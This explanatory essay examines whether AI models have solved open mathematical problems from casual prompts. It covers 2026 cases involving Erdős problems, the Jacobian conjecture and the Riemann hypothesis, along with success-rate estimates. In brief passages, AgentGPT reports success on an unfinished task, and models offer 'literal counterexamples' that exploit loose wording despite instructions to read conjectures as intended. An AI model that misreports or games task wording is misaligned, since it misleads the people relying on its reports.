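# Can AI Systems Solve Hard Open Problems by Accident from Casual Prompts?

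## What would count as solving a hard problem by accident?

Since late 2025, people with little mathematical training have typed short requests into AI systems and received correct answers to open mathematical questions. Many others have made similar requests and received confident answers that were wrong or repeated published work. Whether a correct answer counts as an accident depends on what the person knew, expected and asked for, and on how much hidden work took place between the request and the answer.

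The systems discussed here are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of writing to produce text piece by piece. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude come up most often. A prompt is whatever the user types to start the model. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers measure its output in tokens, units of about three-quarters of an English word. An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps. It can run a program, read the result and try something else. It can also hand parts of the job to copies of itself, called subagents.

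An open problem is a question to which nobody has published an answer, and it is not necessarily hard. Generations of specialists have tried and failed to solve some open problems, while others remain open because nobody cared enough to try. The Erdős problems, more than a thousand questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and now catalogued on a public website, include both kinds.

To settle a problem, a mathematician usually needs a proof or a counterexample. A proof is a series of logical steps from accepted facts to the claim. If one step is wrong, everything after it may be false, as Anthropic notes in an account of checking Fermat's Last Theorem by computer, and experts can need months or years to understand a new proof well enough to trust it. A counterexample is a single case that shows a general claim to be false. For example, the Jacobian conjecture held that if a certain kind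 of function stretches volume by the same factor everywhere, it can always be reversed. In 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a three-dimensional function that meets this condition but sends several starting points to the same place, so it cannot be reversed. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* explains that this one function disproves the conjecture for three or more dimensions. Anyone with algebra software can check the function. A proof of the conjecture would have had to cover infinitely many functions.

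### Four meanings of "by accident"

People who talk about accidental solutions may have any of four things in mind, and a single case need not involve them all.

One condition is that the prompt, whether short, vague or joking, gives the model no expert guidance on how to solve the problem. Length is a poor guide to this, since a specialist can name the right technique in six words and an enthusiastic page may contain nothing useful. In a clear example from Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to the model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the important points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero lie on a single line. These points govern how the prime numbers are spread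 out.

Another meaning is that the user does not expect the request to work. This is separate from the wording, since a professor may have no hope for an expert prompt and an amateur may be confident that an empty one will work. Anthropic called Sumner's request "an unreasonable challenge".

Sometimes a result is accidental because it differs from what the user asked for. Claude did not prove the Riemann hypothesis in Sumner's session, but it proved a related theorem that Sumner had not asked for. The theorem raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Anthropic called this an "unintended byproduct". The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that he saw no route from these methods to the hypothesis itself. Even a figure of 100 per cent would not prove it, because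 there are infinitely many zeros and a sparse set could lie off the line without lowering the percentage.

Finally, the user may be unable to recognise the result. A correct proof that the user cannot follow is only a candidate solution until somebody competent has read it. Several of these meanings can apply to one case. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced training, gave ChatGPT an Erdős problem on an idle afternoon without knowing its history, and that experts had to work out what the answer meant.

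An accidental solution is a correct result that the user did not expect, did not ask for, or could not recognise without help. A casual prompt is neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

### What lies behind a short prompt

None of this establishes how little effort a solution took. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, point out in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that a generic prompt can conceal the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer. Such a prompt can also conceal the cost of computing.

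Sumner's request shows how much work a short prompt can start. Claude produced 31 million tokens, or roughly 23 million words, over two sessions. In the first it tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of small programs. According to Anthropic, two subagents developed the key ideas, 13 fed suggestions to them, 30 looked for new ideas and found none, another 13 checked the arguments, and the last two helped write the paper. Sumner contributed mostly encouragement along the lines of "keep going". Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) calls this way of working "surprisingly informal", though that describes only Sumner's prompts.

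The model was also an unreleased research version, so the public could not have repeated the experiment that week by copying the prompt. Its abilities came from training that had finished before Sumner typed anything. Cunningham and Rush suggest that discoveries may have begun when they did because developers, who had previously trained models only on human writing, started also training them directly on tasks whose answers can be checked by a program or against real-world results.

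Sumner also chose a famous problem, one that was stated exactly and for which mathematicians had spent decades building tools. Claude's advance combined recent work by four of them, Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh, with a paper that Bombieri published in 2000. Someone who takes a question from the Erdős website gets similar help, because other people have already stated it precisely and recorded that nobody seems to have answered it.

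Checking the result took even more expertise. Claude's subagents searched for counterexamples, re-proved the result from scratch and went through 54 papers to see whether anyone had found it before. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then studied the proof, two outside specialists examined the paper at short notice, and another employee worked with Claude on a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Sumner did not need to follow the argument at any stage, but he had colleagues who could. A stricter test of the casual prompt would have an outsider use the same words with a public model, an ordinary subscription and no number theorists as colleagues.

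### Two positions

One view is that a model able to solve a problem may only need to be asked. On this view, the model has the ability once training ends, and the prompt only brings it out, which researchers call elicitation. A sufficiently able model chooses its own methods, so the user only has to supply the question. Not knowing how hard the problem is may even help. Most serious mathematicians would never attempt the Riemann hypothesis, because failure is nearly certain and their time is limited, but a casual user would spend an afternoon at most and may not know that the problem is considered hopeless.

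Suppose that one casual request in a million succeeds, and that the attempts are independent. Three million requests then give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, since 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^3,000,000 is about 0.95. But these assumptions may not hold. If a problem is wholly beyond a model, the chance is zero however many people ask, and a million users who put the same question to the same model are not making a million independent attempts.

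The opposing view is that such requests mostly yield text that looks like a solution. A language model can produce something in the form of a proof whether or not the argument holds, and the people least able to write an expert prompt are also the least able to spot the flaw. In *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax (2025) argued that far more people have been fooled than have made real breakthroughs, so anyone who believes they have one should start by doubting it. A commenter on that essay went further, claiming that language models help with demanding work only when users could have done it themselves. eggsyntax thought this too strong, even in 2025.

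If one answer in a thousand is right, and half of the wrong ones look right to the person who asked, then only about one in 500 of the answers that look right is correct.

Both calculations can be correct, because the optimist is counting successes across all users and the sceptic is estimating the chance that a single answer to a single user is right. They do disagree about how fast the success rate is rising, whether easy checks can sort the good answers from the bad, and how much of each celebrated success came from specialists whom the prompt did not mention.

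### How the question arose

In an early test of the idea in 2023, a user told AgentGPT to solve the hard AI alignment problem. AgentGPT was a website that ran one of OpenAI's models in a loop so that it could set itself tasks and carry them out. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually intend, and researchers do not agree on what a full solution would look like. The attempt lasted 30 seconds before the free trial expired, and AgentGPT reported that the task had succeeded, which the user found funny. One reader replied that such prompts obviously would not work and that simpler tasks would teach people more. Another proposed letting the model write code, run it, test its hypotheses and try again, which is roughly what Claude's subagents were doing three years later.

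By early 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had been asking why models that had memorised so much of human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. A moderately intelligent person with the same memory, he argued, surely would have. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) repeated an answer from 2023, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them," but added that this now seemed less clear.

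Cole Wyeth wrote on the forum LessWrong that language models "have never done anything important." Abram Demski responded by asking for counterexamples and offered one he had heard secondhand. A chemist stuck on one step of a synthesis had asked a language model what was going wrong. The model gave a plausible explanation and suggested a change to the setup. The change worked, and the chemist could not find the idea in print even once he knew what to search for. Demski thought this was possible because a model may piece together facts that no single document contains. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities, and the model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris. He conceded that the experimenters already knew the answer.

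In their replies, readers struggled to find a clean case. One cited an AI system that had given a research team five hypotheses, one of which matched the team's unpublished result. Sceptics answered that one of five guesses is likely to sound right to somebody who already knows the answer, and that the system had been given a related earlier finding. Another reader cited FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that set a record on a problem about arranging points so that no three fall in a line. It had generated millions of programs, of which a few worked. A third example was a mathematics paper whose human authors credited language models with a conjecture and an elegant proof, but they had picked that proof from many bad ones and had already proved the result themselves. Luck is at least easier to rule out in mathematics, because a model is unlikely to guess the answer to a problem that is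 hard to solve and easy to check.

Later that year, Gwern's essay *LLM Daydreaming* sharpened the puzzle by pointing out that tens of millions of people had used these models seriously, so there ought to have been at least some examples. Gwern suggested that a model does nothing between requests, whereas a human mind goes on combining stray facts in the background. The essay proposed a program that would draw pairs of concepts at random, ask one model for a connection between them and have another discard the dull ones, perhaps at 20 times the usual cost. If that diagnosis were right, idle questions would seldom be enough, because the valuable combinations are the ones nobody knows to ask about. Claude's work on the zeta function only partly fits this explanation, since nobody asked for that combination of papers, but Claude found it after being told to work on something else. RAND's *We'll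 Be Arguing for Years* (2025) allowed that a researcher might "stumble across" a prompt that produced a breakthrough, but expected years of dispute over whether AI's contributions were new or important. Events have since overtaken that debate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, lists AI results from between May and November 2026, including results on two of the most famous problems in mathematics.

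*The Fate of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a short story by Rich Schwartz on Brown University's mathematics site, describes a proof that only appears to come from a casual prompt. A twenty-year-old travel influencer tweets that she has just proved the Riemann hypothesis, "whatever that is", with the prompt "The Riemann Hypothesis: Do it up, Bro." Her lover managed the team of AI agents that had been hunting the proof, and the team thought it would be cool to let her send the last message. "Do it up, Bro" was a formal command that invoked a patented 168-page prompt on how the machine should organise its thinking. The computation blackened the skies over three cities for two weeks.

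In the story, the proof appears on the first day of 2032. The real proof came in November 2026, and Alpöge obtained it by working with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account at length. Alpöge wrote that "I guided us to the right situation", which meant combining two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and that Claude far outpaced him from there. The influencer had never heard of the problem, whereas Alpöge wrote that he lost "a principal guiding light" when it was solved.

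## Has it already happened?

It happened at least three times in 2026. A software engineer in January, an amateur in April and a programmer at Anthropic in August each gave a model a request with no expert guidance and got back correct mathematics that nobody had published. People often group the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in July with these cases, but the man behind it does mathematics for a living. Some press accounts also conflate the August case with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, which came about very differently.

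In autumn 2025 OpenAI employees announced on X that GPT-5 had solved several Erdős problems. Heise's *Creative solution* recalls that Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, then pointed out that the model had only found solutions already in print. Late that year Liam Price and Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, began giving a free version of ChatGPT open problems picked at random from the same website. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* credits the pair with starting a craze, and an AI researcher gave each of them a ChatGPT Pro subscription to encourage it, so many people were already trying before anyone had a success worth reporting.

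### Neel Somani's pasted problem, January 2026

Neel Somani, a software engineer and former quantitative researcher, spent a weekend in January testing OpenAI's then-newest model, GPT-5.2, on mathematics. He pasted an Erdős problem into ChatGPT, let it think for 15 minutes and came back to a full solution, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*. He wanted a baseline for when language models could solve open problems and when they struggled, rather than a proof of that particular theorem.

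In its working, ChatGPT used textbook facts about whole numbers, such as Bertrand's postulate, which guarantees a prime between any number greater than 1 and its double. It also found a 2013 post on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, in which Noam Elkies of Harvard had solved a similar problem. ChatGPT's proof differed from Elkies' in important ways and gave a more complete answer to a version of the question that Erdős had posed.

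One Slashdot reader objected that the model might have failed without the head start the old post gave it. That may be true, and it makes the result less original, but the prompt was still casual, because Somani pasted in a problem and the model found the post. Another reader thought it "pretty obvious" that skilled mathematicians were behind such results, using AI as a tool, but in this case the user was a programmer who had left the model alone for 15 minutes.

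Somani read the proof himself and then used software from the company Harmonic to formalise it, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check each step. The proof passed. He could therefore judge the answer, at least with the help of a tool, and it answered the question he had asked. The success seems to have surprised him, although he was testing the model and so had to allow for it. The case is an early example of an accidental solution mostly because the prompt gave the model no help.

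### Liam Price and problem 1196, April 2026

Price's problem was harder, and specialists had worked on it. It concerns what Erdős called primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers greater than 1 in which no member divides another. The numbers 6, 10 and 15 form a primitive set, but 3, 7 and 21 do not, because 3 divides 21. The primes form an infinite primitive set.

Erdős gave every primitive set a score, which is the sum of 1/(a log a) over all its members a, where log is the natural logarithm. The set {6, 10, 15} scores about 0.16. Erdős showed that no primitive set can score above a certain maximum, and he conjectured that only the set of all primes reaches it. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, proved the conjecture in 2022 as part of his doctoral thesis.

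Problem 1196 is about sets with no small members. Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member is at least x, the score is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. Lichtman also tried to prove this but got stuck. His best general bound, from 2023, was about 40 per cent higher than the conjectured one.

Price knew none of this. He was giving Erdős problems to GPT-5.4 Pro to see what it came up with, which he told Scientific American he sometimes did.

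Price's prompt was generic but not careless. A reader copied it into the Hacker News discussion *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, started by the user pr337h4m. Price told the model not to search the internet and described the task as a test of whether it could craft "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs". He named the subject as number theory and primitive sets, asked for a "full unconditional proof or disproof", and ended by repeating that the argument might need creative elements. The word "unconditional" rules out a proof that depends on another unproved conjecture, and a complete beginner would be unlikely to think of including it. But Price could have sent almost the same text with many other problems, and nothing in it suggested a method. The model thought for 80 minutes and 17 seconds.

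Everyone who had worked on the problem before had begun with much the same standard moves. According to Tao, the first was to translate the question from whole numbers into a continuous setting, where calculus applies. GPT-5.4 Pro stayed with whole numbers and used a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the current state.

The process starts from a large number and keeps dividing out prime factors at random. From 60 it might go to 30, then to 6, then to 2, and finish at 1. Each number on such a path divides all the earlier ones, so a primitive set can have at most one member on any path. If it had two, one would divide the other. The chances that a random path visits each member of the set therefore add up to at most 1. If the steps are weighted so that the chance of visiting a large number a is very close to 1/(a log a), this total is very close to Erdős's score,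 so the score cannot be much more than 1. The proof shows that the excess over 1 is at most some constant divided by log x.

Tao traced most of the tools to methods related to the LYM inequality, a classic result about families of sets in which no set contains another. Scientific American reports that the key formula was well known in neighbouring parts of mathematics, but that nobody had thought to use it on this kind of question. Tao thought that the people who had looked at the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one", and that the problem may have been easier than anyone supposed.

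Price could see only that he had "what looked like a right solution". He sent it to Barreto, who realised that it was special and told the experts. Lichtman called the raw output "quite poor" and said that an expert had to sift through it to work out what it meant. He and Tao then wrote a shorter proof that brings out the main idea, and they already see other uses for it. Tao spoke of "a new way to think about large numbers and their anatomy", but thought it was too early to judge its long-term significance. The website now lists the problem as solved, and heise reports that the proof has passed a check in Lean.

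After the news broke, some Hacker News readers tried the problem themselves. One reported that the newer GPT-5.5 Pro had produced a proof of the bound in 17 minutes. A second, using the free version of ChatGPT, did not come close to a proof. A third had an answer after 20 minutes and wrote, "I wish I was math smart to know if it worked or not." These reports are anecdotal, and nobody in the thread seems to have checked the new proofs. Like Price, the third reader could not tell whether the answer was right, but Price had Barreto to ask.

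Price is the best example so far of an outsider solving a respectable open problem with a public model. He asked for a solution to this problem, so the result was not a by-product. It was accidental because he had no particular reason to expect success and could not tell by himself what he had found. He was also better placed than a random member of the public, with months of practice at this, a subscription that somebody else had paid for, and a friend who knew whom to contact.

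### Levent Alpöge and the Jacobian conjecture, July 2026

On 19 July, the day of the World Cup final, Levent Alpöge casually announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture is false. Monash Lens used his message as the title of its article, *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx*. He had found the counterexample with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public a few weeks earlier.

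People had long tried and failed to settle the conjecture. Ludwig Kraus stated the two-dimensional version in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller extended it to any number of dimensions in 1939. Two well-known twentieth-century mathematicians, Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, published proofs that turned out to contain subtle errors. In 1998 Stephen Smale, another Fields medallist, put the conjecture on a list of problems for the next century. Yet a counterexample might be quite short. Polynomial functions that stretch volume evenly are easy to write down, and so are ones that send two points to the same place, but nobody could find one that did both. A Math Stack Exchange user remarked in 2017 that, for all anyone knew, "some smart undergraduate" could write down a formula that would do it.

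The formula Claude found fits in a single post on X. It sends three different points to the same point, and its Jacobian determinant, which measures the stretching, is −2 everywhere. Someone had checked the counterexample in Lean by the time Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London woke up the next morning. The two-dimensional version that Kraus began with is still open.

Alpöge's post was casual, but a professional mathematician had helped him choose the problem. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested it to him. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, greeted the news as the return of the "gentleman scientist", the wealthy amateur who follows his own curiosity. Roytburg replied that Alpöge is not a hobbyist. He was valedictorian at Harvard and has spent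 a decade using algorithms on this kind of problem.

None of that rules out a casual prompt, since experts can write those too, but little is known about what the prompt said. In July, according to Monash Lens, neither the prompt nor the output was public. In August, Anthropic said in a footnote to its account of Sumner's session that the prompt had included encouragement similar to Sumner's, but it did not publish the wording. The rest of the prompt could have been a bare request or a page of technical advice.

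The missing part of the prompt matters more here than it would for a long proof. Monash Lens suggests that the difficulty lay in finding a good way to search an enormous space of possible functions. If Alpöge told Claude which kinds of function to try, he may have solved much of the problem in a sentence. If he only asked it to settle the conjecture and encouraged it, then anyone with access to Fable 5 might have done the same that week. Until the full prompt is available, this case is evidence of what a public model could do when prompted by an expert, and it should not be counted as a casual success. It doesn't fit the other meanings of an accident either, because Alpöge could recognize the result at once and there is no sign that he was looking for something else.

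### Jarred Sumner's attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, August 2026

Two weeks later, on 3 August, Alpöge's colleague Jarred Sumner told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, according to The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sumner is a software developer who left school at 16. The two sessions that followed did not yield a proof, but the second produced the theorem that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros lie on the critical line.

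After the first session failed, Sumner offered Claude encouragement, including "believe in yourself", but no better idea. Anthropic thinks this helped, because Claude had started out sceptical that it could make meaningful progress.

The theorem goes back to techniques that Hugh Montgomery introduced in 1973 for studying how the zeros are spaced. Those techniques required assuming the Riemann hypothesis, so they couldn't be used to show how many zeros obey it. Recent work by four mathematicians, which Claude combined with Bombieri's paper, had removed that assumption.

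To join the two, Claude used a quadratic form, a formula that assigns each function in some collection a number that can be positive or negative, as x² − y² does for a pair of numbers. Zeros on the critical line produce the positive part of this form, and zeros off the line produce the negative part. Claude then needed to show that the form has a high rank, meaning many independent non-zero directions. Bounds of this kind use a simple fact about lists of numbers. If the numbers on a list add up to 10, and their squares also add up to 10, then at least ten of them are not zero, because the square of the total can never exceed the sum of the squares times the count of non-zero entries. Number theorists know how to calculate the two sums needed for such a bound from the primes. Anthropic singled out Claude's "courage" in treating the positive and negative parts together instead of trying to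 separate them.

James Maynard of Oxford saw no route from here to the hypothesis itself, but he was impressed. He told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", and that this seemed to be one. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology considered the result further evidence that AI can do interesting research, as opposed to solving specific problems that people feed into it. His point bears more directly on accidental solutions, because Claude had failed at the question it was given and found a better one nearby.

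Claude's subagents began checking the argument before any human had read it. They ran thousands of numerical tests against known zeros and refereed one another's work, and Claude recommended that a human number theorist validate the findings. Alpöge and his Anthropic colleague Ralph Furman then wrote a concise version for experts. The outside specialists were Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston. Goldston was one of the four mathematicians whose work Claude had built on, so he was well placed to notice a misuse of it. The Lean version also passed.

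Sumner's case is the only one that fits all four meanings of "by accident". He supplied no mathematics, had no good reason to expect a result, received a theorem he had not asked for, and could not have told whether it was right. Price's case is still the better test of what an outsider can do with a public model.

The story was also exaggerated as it spread. The summary attached to The Korea Daily's article says AI solved the Riemann hypothesis "after a high school dropout typed three words into Claude". Those words are presumably "believe in yourself", because "take a real stab" is four. The article itself correctly credits the full proof to Alpöge and Claude.

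### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

Anthropic wrote in August that it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. The proof that arrived three months later came from a different idea. There were other AI results in between, including an OpenAI model's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October. This weaker statement says that the zeros stay at least some fixed distance from the edge of the strip where they can occur. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) noted that human experts had unpacked that proof, unlike other recent ones. Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, with an OpenAI announcement about the method of the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, and ends on 16 November.

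Stepanov's method proves an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields, which are number systems where counting wraps round as it does on a clock. The proof limits how many points such a curve can have. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that vanishes many times at each point. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, counting repeats, so if it vanishes ten times at each point, the curve has at most 100 points. More repeats give a tighter limit. But it is hard to say what vanishing many times would mean for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge compared this difficulty to that of trying to differentiate whole numbers.

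According to the account that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge steered Claude towards the right setting, and Claude then suggested replacing the missing repeats with a chain of theta lifts, one for each repeat. Theta lifts are operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one group of symmetries to another. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this one line from Claude to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and wrote that there had been tens of such moments.

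The Riemann proof took far more guidance than a casual prompt provides. The newsletter *No. 035* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report by Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, who described months of repeated, expert-guided work and contrasted it with 377 results that OpenAI had released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Kakaes wrote in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. The "months" probably include earlier work that Claude did with Alpöge, the number theorist who guided it, because his timeline for the proof itself covers only about six weeks.

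It must also have taken a great deal of computing, though how much is unclear. *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), an anonymous post on the blog Grey Enlightenment, complained on the day of the announcement that Alpöge had not disclosed the amount. The post gives no figures to support its title, but the proof's length, about 17 million lines of Lean code, allows a rough estimate. If Claude wrote all of it, at a guess of ten tokens a line, the final text alone would come to 170 million tokens, not counting failed attempts. That is more than five times the output of Sumner's two sessions.

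There was no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no explanatory comments. Alpöge and Claude had drafted a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and Alpöge decided not to publish it. His four-page note describes the argument only in fragments. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the note "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

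Within a day, volunteers had organised checks of the code, which the Lean and Mathlib communities describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the archive on their own machines and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that its final theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as already stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so Alpöge could not have proved a weaker statement under the same name. Several checking programs then went through the proof, and all of them accepted it. Outsiders had written some of these programs in other programming languages, which guarded against a fault in Lean itself. The communities declared "full confidence" that the proof is correct. Anthropic researchers have since cut it to about 76,000 lines, according to The Korea Daily.

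The $1 million prize will take longer. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute requires a qualifying publication, then a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Alpöge had cared about the problem since he was a student. He set out to solve it and got the theorem he wanted, along with a generalisation to a wider family of functions. Hardly anybody else expected the proof. In mid-October Tao had suggested that humans and AI together might prove it by around 2050. Mowshowitz reports that when somebody asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05 per cent and called anything above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated.

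Like Price, Alpöge needed outside help to know that his answer was right, and most of that help came from a computer. He understood the plan far better than Price understood Markov chains, but he has said that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and Maier concludes that nobody, including Alpöge, can explain it from end to end. At 100 pages a day, he would need almost seven years to read the prose draft.

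## How often does a plain prompt solve an open problem?

At least three casual requests produced new mathematics in 2026, but nobody knows how many similar requests failed, so these cases cannot give a success rate. To estimate one, researchers have to choose the problems in advance and report the result for each. In trials of this kind in the second half of 2026, the best models solved roughly 3 to 6 per cent of hard open problems without mathematical guidance. A model offered answers to 41 per cent of a random sample of newly published conjectures at the first request, but no expert checked those answers.

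### What the success stories leave out

Terence Tao raised the problem of unreported failures in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote his remark that "successes are announced and failures are not", and add that this leaves a count of successes without a count of attempts.

Suppose that 100,000 people each casually ask a chatbot to solve one open problem, and that each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of getting a correct solution. On average, ten would succeed. Newspapers could then print ten true stories about amateurs who had solved open problems, while about 99,990 people had nothing to report. The same ten stories could appear if only 20 people had tried and half of them had succeeded, so a reader can't work out the success rate without knowing the number of attempts.

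Unusually, some of Liam Price and Kevin Barreto's misses became public. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that on Christmas morning 2025 Barreto announced that a model had solved problem 333. A few hours later another user of the Erdős website pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted that this was the second time he had mistaken an already solved problem for an open one. By 4 January the pair had a solution to problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one. The article gives no count of the problems they failed to solve, and people who fail usually have no reason to post anything.

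A user can also ask more than once. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For an even chance of at least one success, a user would need about 6,900 attempts if p is 1 in 10,000, or 23 if p is 3 per cent.

Repeated attempts by one model are far from independent, though. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, and Thomas Bloom of the Erdős website built a benchmark of 68 open Erdős conjectures for comparing models. Besides the official test, they had an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra try most of the conjectures several times, with varying budgets. It solved one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, and three more in only some attempts. It made 172 attempts on 56 of the others and solved none of them.

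In total, 14 of the 192 attempts succeeded, or about 7 per cent. If every attempt had an independent 7 per cent chance, six out of six would succeed about once in seven million tries. The chance evidently depends on the problem, and for most of these problems it was close to zero. Adamczewski and Bloom think that the model's six solutions to the same problem contain three distinct arguments.

The formula can therefore greatly overstate the chance of success. If a model always solves five problems in every hundred and never solves the other 95, one attempt at a random problem succeeds 5 per cent of the time. The formula would predict a 99.4 per cent chance of success after 100 attempts at that problem, but the real chance would still be 5 per cent. After a few failures, a casual user would probably do better to try another problem. But retrying sometimes helps, since Astra failed at least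 once on three of the five conjectures it solved.

The choice of problems also affects the likely outcome for the 100,000 idle users. The expected number of successes is ten whether or not their attempts are independent. But if they all ask the same model about the same famous problem, most likely nobody will succeed, and there is a small chance that thousands will. Ten scattered successes are more plausible if people spread out over many problems, as Price and Barreto did.

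### A random sample of new conjectures

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) avoided the selection problem by drawing conjectures at random. A conjecture is a statement that a mathematician thinks is true but has not proved. The team built a dataset, OpenConjecture, from mathematics papers posted online since February 2026, and used AI models to filter out statements that were not open, which left 1,924 conjectures. They drew 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each.

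A model received the conjecture, the whole paper it came from and an instruction to "make a sustained attempt to prove or refute" it. The prompt called for rigour and exact citations, and described an honest "unresolved" as much better than a flawed proof. It contained no advice on how to solve any particular conjecture. This counts as a casual prompt, although an idle user would write something shorter.

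If the model left a conjecture unresolved, the team passed it to a stronger model along with the failed attempt, and then to a third.

| Pass | Model | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples offered | Proofs offered | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | $0.97 |
| Second | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | $0.41 |
| Third | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | $1.71 |

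The first pass comes closest to what a casual user does. A single request per conjecture, at about a dollar each, produced candidate solutions to 82 of the 200 conjectures. After all passes, the models had produced candidate counterexamples to 70 conjectures and candidate proofs of 55, leaving 75 unresolved. The later passes had lower yields, but they used different models on the conjectures that were still unresolved, so it is hard to say how much a second request alone would have helped.

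Each answer was then reviewed by a fresh copy of the model that had produced it. These reviewers accepted 84 per cent of the answers, or about 105 of the 125, which would be just over half of the whole sample. But a model and its copy may make the same mistakes, and no experts checked the results. Jenne and colleagues warn against reading their figures as the rate at which AI solves open problems.

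Even a correct answer may contribute very little. Of the counterexamples that passed review in the first two passes, a model classed about 60 per cent as examples any specialist would have on a standard list of things to try, and the rest as routine variations on them. One conjecture about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines, failed for five points joined in a ring. But in the third pass, five of the six counterexamples needed a choice that was not obvious.

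Some counterexamples worked only because the author had stated the conjecture loosely. One model offered the trivial group, which has a single element, as a counterexample to a conjecture in number theory, but a mathematician who writes "every group" may well mean to exclude that one. Another model refuted a conjecture with a graph that had one point and no lines, and labelled it a "literal counterexample". In several answers, the models explained that they had refuted the conjecture exactly as stated, then listed the small changes that would rescue it. They offered these counterexamples even though they were prompted to read each conjecture as its authors intended. An author would probably be glad to hear about the slip, but would still want to know whether the intended statement is true.

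The filters had missed that nine of the proved conjectures were already settled, either in a revised version of the paper or in a later one. The model gave its own argument for three of these. Other proofs followed almost immediately from published results. Some looked original to Jenne and colleagues, but they are not specialists in most of the fields involved.

Failed attempts could look nearly as good as successful ones. A typical unresolved answer in the third pass contained eight smaller statements with proofs and seemed close to a solution. But longer answers with more proved statements were no more likely to lead to a solution in the next pass. In one case, according to the third model's answer, a central inequality in the second model's attempt was false.

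The yield is probably high because research papers often include conjectures that their authors have not seriously tried to prove, or that they expect somebody to settle soon. If nobody has checked the standard counterexamples, a model that checks them for a dollar will sometimes find one that works. Famous conjectures have already been tested this way many times, so 41 per cent is not a reasonable estimate of a model's chance of settling one.

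### Trials with stricter checks

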